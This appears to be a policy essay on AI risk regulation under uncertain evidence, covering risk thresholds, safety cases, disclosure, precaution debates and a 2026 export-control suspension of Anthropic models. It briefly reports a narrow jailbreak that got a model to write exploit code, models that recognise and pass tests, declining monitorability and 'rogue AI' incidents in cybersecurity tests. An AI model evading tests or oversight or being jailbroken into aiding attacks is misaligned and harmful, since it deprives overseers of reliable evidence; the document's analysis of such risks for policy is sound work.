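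| A reasoned safety argument | Show that the risk is acceptable despite the doubt | Write something persuasive rather than sound | A bad argument releases a dangerous model |
| Disclosure | Publish that the tests settled nothing | Leave out or obscure the worst parts | People know about the danger but nobody reduces it |

A duty that applies only after a positive finding of risk and a duty that applies until the risk is ruled out can lead to opposite results on the same evidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger, is an example. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a doubling. METR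 attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic's estimate, published with Claude Mythos 5.2, was 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits of the statistical model, the estimate was 2 or more. If the duty applies only when a doubling has been found, it does not apply here, because 1.88 is below 2. If the duty applies unless the company can rule out a doubling with 95% confidence, it does apply, because the company has not ruled one out.

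Anthropic concluded from these figures that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who reports them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The day after the model's release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Its policy's wording, "observe or expect", allowed it to reach this conclusion even though the measurement could not establish it.

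If a duty applies only after a positive finding, a company also has a reason to leave "positive" undefined. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the company's higher biology threshold, but asked what score would have changed the company's mind. If nobody sets that score in advance, each new model can be slightly more capable than the last without any of them triggering the duty.

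Deciding that a model is not dangerous can also be a close judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for helping experts make new kinds of weapons, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It still restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. A company can reduce the damage from a wrong judgment by adding some safeguards before it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

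Which error is worse depends on the size of the possible harm, so lawmakers who choose one rule for all dangers will get some of them wrong. Safeguards for the imagined model cost $10 million. If the possible harm is $200 million, leaving them out costs an expected $37 million, and the duty to rule danger out gives the better result. If the possible harm is only $20 million, leaving them out costs an expected $3.7 million, and requiring a positive finding is better.

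The model was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company owes the EU a risk assessment, but the model is below California's threshold. Both thresholds can be applied without testing the model. However, the EU assessment relies on the company's unreliable tests, so the company still needs another basis for choosing safeguards.

As under the EU's Code, the company can make a safety argument by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and arguing that its controls would prevent the harm. In early 2025, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, recommended preparing to make such arguments because it was becoming harder to show that models lacked dangerous abilities (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*).

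This approach relies on a question that people can more often answer, but it also requires evidence that the controls work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of AISI found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An argument that relies on oversight can therefore become outdated when the next model arrives.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a coherent safety case no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. They propose that the decision-maker show they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and list what they do not understand. They tried the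 method on two scenarios but have not yet given the proposed tests to real decision-makers.

Updates create another weakness. Anthropic describes how each new model changes its previous argument, which is efficient when models come out every few months. But Mowshowitz worries that the company could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time and keep the argument after it is no longer credible. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a new argument after a fixed number of releases.

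Disclosing doubt is the least burdensome duty, and it lets other people check the company's reasoning. The dispute over the research threshold was possible because Anthropic had published its estimate and given METR access to internal data. But Anthropic also removed a lot from METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also means that the public may learn least about the most dangerous findings. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid much of this conflict.

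Disclosure also helps only if people read what companies publish. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Painter has warned that companies could publish detailed evaluations that no outside expert examines. Outsiders who do read an evaluation closely still cannot install safeguards on the company's model.

### When nothing can lift the duty

The main objection to a duty to mitigate a risk until tests rule it out is that the duty becomes permanent once the tests stop working. Every new model is then treated as dangerous, so the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and users of harmless models face restrictions they do not need. For example, Anthropic's safeguards on Fable block most biology research tasks, and much of that research is presumably legitimate.

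The company also loses its reason to test, so the rule no longer encourages research. In the earlier example, a company could buy a $1 million test, and clearing a safe product saved it $10 million in safeguards. Suppose 80% of products are safe, but the test can now clear only 5% of those. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 million = $400,000, which is less than the price of the test, so the company will not buy it.

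Treating models alike is reasonable when nobody can tell which ones are dangerous. If each has an 18% chance of being dangerous and the break-even probability is 5%, all of them should have safeguards. The threshold can still exclude models plainly too weak to do the harm. This does not answer the complaint about permanence, but there are three ways to deal with that.

One option is to replace the threshold with a fixed minimum. Every model above some modest size would have the same basic protections, and companies would stop arguing about a question that their tests cannot settle. Stronger safeguards could still depend on what a model has done in tests, since tests remain good at showing that a model has at least a certain level of ability. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that security must at least guard against demonstrated abilities and should go further, though nobody can specify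 how far. A common minimum also gives companies a reason to make the protections less burdensome. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with safeguards that Anthropic says are as robust. Vetted organisations can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

Another option is an expiry date. If the safeguards themselves lapse after a year, the unmeasured risk is again treated as safe, and a company can wait for the date instead of doing research. It is better for the decision to expire while the safeguards stay in place until a regulator either renews them, giving reasons, or ends them. The date should apply to the rule rather than to an individual model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a yearly review of each model would often cover one that its users had already stopped using.

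The third approach is to rely on evidence from real use, which does not depend on an artificial test. Painter suggested that companies might base triggers on measures of use or on incident reports. Anthropic already used such evidence in August, when it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after incidents during cybersecurity tests, some of which affected real organisations.

Those incidents also show that such evidence can arrive late. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that they took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, Anthropic found its own incidents in a review it began only after OpenAI disclosed one. A duty that depends on incident reports therefore needs a duty to look for incidents. Otherwise, companies will have the same reason to stay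 ignorant that makers of untested chemicals had.

Evidence from use is also better for assessing common failures than rare disasters. If a company checks n independent uses and finds no incident, it can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean uses, that limit is 3 in a million, but at that rate a model with a billion uses a month would still cause 3,000 incidents a month. Such a limit is useful for assessing minor misbehaviour but provides very little reassurance about an attack that needs to succeed only once.

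If a model has always had safeguards, a clean record suggests that it is safe with them but cannot show that it would be safe without them. To find out, a company could relax one safeguard at a time for a small group of vetted users and watch what happens. This would be reasonable for cybersecurity help that defenders need, where mistakes are often recoverable, but much harder to justify for biological weapons.

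## Should AI regulation wait for better evidence?

A long record of ordinary use is little evidence about rare disasters, so governments have to decide what to require of AI companies before knowing how large the worst risks are. Some researchers think that such weak evidence justifies only light duties. Others think it justifies requiring companies to show that their models are safe before going further.

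### Forecasts of human extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for restraint in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to the use of one kind of number, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A government that limits people's freedom has to justify doing so, they argue, and a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

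1. **Past cases.** Insurers can count car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. The extinction of animal species says nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
2. **A theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because small ones hit the earth often and the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
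3. **A track record.** Someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting extinction, and a good overall record can hide a habit of overestimating rare events.

Forecasts of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as a reward, but few changed their minds.

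Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how little a track record can show about a forecaster's skill by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Nobody could collect even 1,100 results about global catastrophes, but testing forecasters on rare events in general is more feasible than the original figure implies.

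Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that resilience "must become central" to managing AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

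Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from cyberattacks, whether or not the hacker used AI. Like bank capital, resilience protects against causes that nobody predicted. But it helps least with extinction, the danger that began the argument, because recovery would be impossible. It can also move the cost of safety from the AI company to the hospital.

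### The risks of precaution

Cass Sunstein, who recommended break-even analysis to agencies, has a broader objection to precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids both regulating and not regulating. The principle requires regulators to act against any possible danger to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, but regulation also creates such dangers. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a new drug leaves patients untreated in the meantime. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because some dangers are easier to picture than others.

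For example, AI models that find flaws in software help defenders as well as attackers, so the strong principle would forbid both releasing and withholding them.

Most defenders of precaution hold a weaker view. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts weak versions like this one and supports extra caution about some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds a consistency requirement, under which officials may not take a precaution if the standard of evidence and harm they used to justify it would also forbid it.

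Sunstein's objection does not favour waiting either, because the strong principle also forbids waiting. His objection means officials must compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting, which is hard when neither has been measured.

### Who has to supply the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide regulation, but argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction. AI companies decide much of what researchers can study and what the public learns. Familiar harms that are easy to count also attract more research than new or diffuse ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

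Despite that history, people who ask for evidence may be sincere, and some suspected dangers do turn out to be small. The argument about who controls the information is stronger because it holds even if everyone is sincere. A company may have little reason to produce evidence that could be used to restrict its product, as with untested chemicals. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin by producing evidence, for example through model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistle-blower protection.

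Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five company policies from December 2023 to March 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, but speak for themselves. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield and complain that the policies deal mainly with the mines that companies already know how to detect.

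Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Yet the same policy called for a compelling case that the threats Anthropic had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk from its work, including dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They would accept a guess, as long as the company published it and kept updating it.

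Some of this criticism is now out of date. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess large-scale manipulation. But a company can still describe a risk as "very low" without giving a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably regard the number as a guess anyway. Collman and colleagues agree with them that nobody has a sound method for calculating the risk, but the two groups disagree about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government has not justified restricting AI, while Collman and colleagues conclude that a company has not justified building it.

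Each group also makes a confident claim about the danger from AI that its own standard would seem to rule out, since neither thinks anyone can measure that danger properly. Collman and colleagues say disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction.

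Companies are better placed to carry the burden of proof because they have the models and choose whether to build more. But the burden is useful only if they can meet it. Demanding the exact probability of extinction would have the same fault as OSHA's carcinogen policy, which required proof that no employer or anyone else could give. It is more reasonable to ask companies to test their safeguards, let outsiders examine them and explain what remains unknown.

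### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks and about which protections work arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Whether to regulate now or wait can depend on how long an early rule would last. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, does $20 billion of harm a year. A rule that prevents all the harm costs $1 billion a year, and a study will show within two years whether the product is dangerous. Waiting for the study has an expected cost of $4 billion (0.1 × 20 × 2), while two years of the rule cost $2 billion, so the government should act now.

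Now suppose that, if the study finds the product safe, the rule still has a 30% chance of staying in force for another ten years. This raises the expected cost of acting by $2.7 billion (0.9 × 0.3 × 10) to $4.7 billion, so waiting becomes the better choice. A credible expiry date would make acting the better choice again. People who worry about bad rules becoming permanent therefore have a reason to ask for expiry dates rather than no rules.

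The example assumes that the study will take place whatever the government does. If nobody has to carry it out, waiting two years may produce no evidence and leave the government with the same choice.

### What an unreliable probability rules out

If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, any policy that depends on a forecast of extinction loses its support. A government could not defend a ban on training larger models merely by citing a survey that put the risk at 10%. But most duties in company policies and AI laws also address smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, for which there is better evidence.

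Suppose a duty to report serious incidents costs the industry $20 million a year. It pays for itself if it has at least a 10% chance each year of preventing a $200 million cyberattack. People can judge whether that is plausible without having an opinion on whether AI could cause extinction.

Unreliable forecasts could still be useful if every forecast in the range led to the same decision. If a safeguard were justified at any risk above 0.01%, for example, it would be justified whether the risk was 0.38% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that both figures could be far too high, because the forecasters may share the same bias. The argument would therefore persuade only someone who thinks the forecasts contain some information about the true risk.

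### Very large harms

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If extinction is bad enough, even a minute probability of it seems to justify almost any expense, and the break-even formula has the same weakness.

The answer depends partly on how much a policy would raise or lower the risk. Suppose an official values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, which makes extinction a loss of $8,000 trillion. A restriction that costs $100 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 80,000, which seems easy to achieve.

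But suppose the restriction might lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer. If the official is 60% sure that it would lower the risk, the expected benefit is $160 billion and the restriction is worthwhile. At 55%, the expected benefit is $80 billion and the restriction is not worthwhile. The decision depends on a small difference in confidence about something very hard to know.

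A very large possible harm therefore justifies spending a lot on measures that almost certainly reduce the risk. It does not help an official who is unsure whether a measure would make things better or worse, but it does make research that could answer that question more valuable.

### Cheap measures and duties to produce evidence

Duties to test models, report incidents and give outside evaluators access avoid much of this difficulty. They meet the condition Narayanan and Kapoor set, because they would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They would also produce some of the evidence that Casper and colleagues say is missing. They probably would not increase the risk of catastrophe, as long as the evaluators keep dangerous findings confidential.

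They do not fully answer Collman and colleagues, though. Some evidence may appear only when the disaster happens, and a model that recognises tests can pass all of them. Evidence also protects nobody until someone acts on it, so a duty to produce it needs to come with some interim protection.

A short delay before release is one such protection. A company can end a delay at any time, but it cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite limits on open models as an example of a burdensome restriction for which governments would need a good explanation. Holding the weights back for a month of testing is easier to justify than banning their publication, although repeated one-month delays could amount to a ban.

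Experts seem more comfortable with checks and disclosure than with stopping development. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. These were some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
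| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Most participants also wanted companies to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold, but they disagreed on what else companies should do. One of the most divisive questions was whether to use capability thresholds to decide on a pause in development.

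On average, respondents who worked in the private sector slightly opposed using training compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). They also agreed less that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46). That fits the charge of overconfidence, although many people in the private sector do not work for AI developers.

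The survey is a limited guide to policy. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Most of the problems with saturated tests and with models that recognize when they are being tested became known after the survey.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against an AI danger without publishing its evidence. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so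 it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing.

The department's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter, which Bloomberg later published, did not explain which military uses the models would make possible. The piece also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

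Anthropic understood the government's concern differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past some of a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned that code in its first statement. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it had tested could write the same demonstration.

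If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, removing Fable prevents almost none of the harm, and the break-even probability becomes very high. But Anthropic's tests covered only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and that someone will probably discover a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of such abilities. Officials may have feared that Fable's safeguards would eventually fail this way. That would be a more serious reason for removing it, and comparisons with weaker models would not address it.

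Officials have said little that would help outsiders decide. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent a letter asking for the department's evidence, technical evaluations and criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

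| Question | What is public | What officials left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| What was the danger? | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Which uses, and how likely they were |
| What had the jailbreak revealed? | Anthropic's account of Amazon's report and its tests of other models | Whether the government agreed with that account |
| Who assessed the risk? | Kessler's reference to CAISI | The methods and results |
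| Why did the order end? | New commitments from Anthropic and a fresh evaluation of the risk | What standard the models had to meet |

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the order, although strong safeguards can still leave more risk than a government will accept.

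The order harmed security as well as Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. It was an example of the problem Sunstein described, because it withheld a tool from both attackers and defenders.

On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew all the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Hindustan Times'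 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Governments sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers use it. But they can share it privately with legislators and with the company, which needs the details to fix the problem. The four House members had offered to hold a classified meeting. Keeping the standard secret is harder to defend than keeping the technique secret, because a company needs to know the standard to meet it.

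Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, companies could hardly release any new models, because nobody knows how to make one immune. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack they help with;
- how little work it takes to turn them into a real attack;
- how easily others can find them.

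Such a scale could help a government decide when to act and a company decide what to fix. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Some of these partners sell models that the scale would rate, so a regulator would need to set the scores that trigger a recall.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks and looks like a reversible measure that both sides might accept, but it had no published end date or conditions and ended after private negotiations. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had still not published its framework for sharing new models before release. The executive order describes that framework as voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it.
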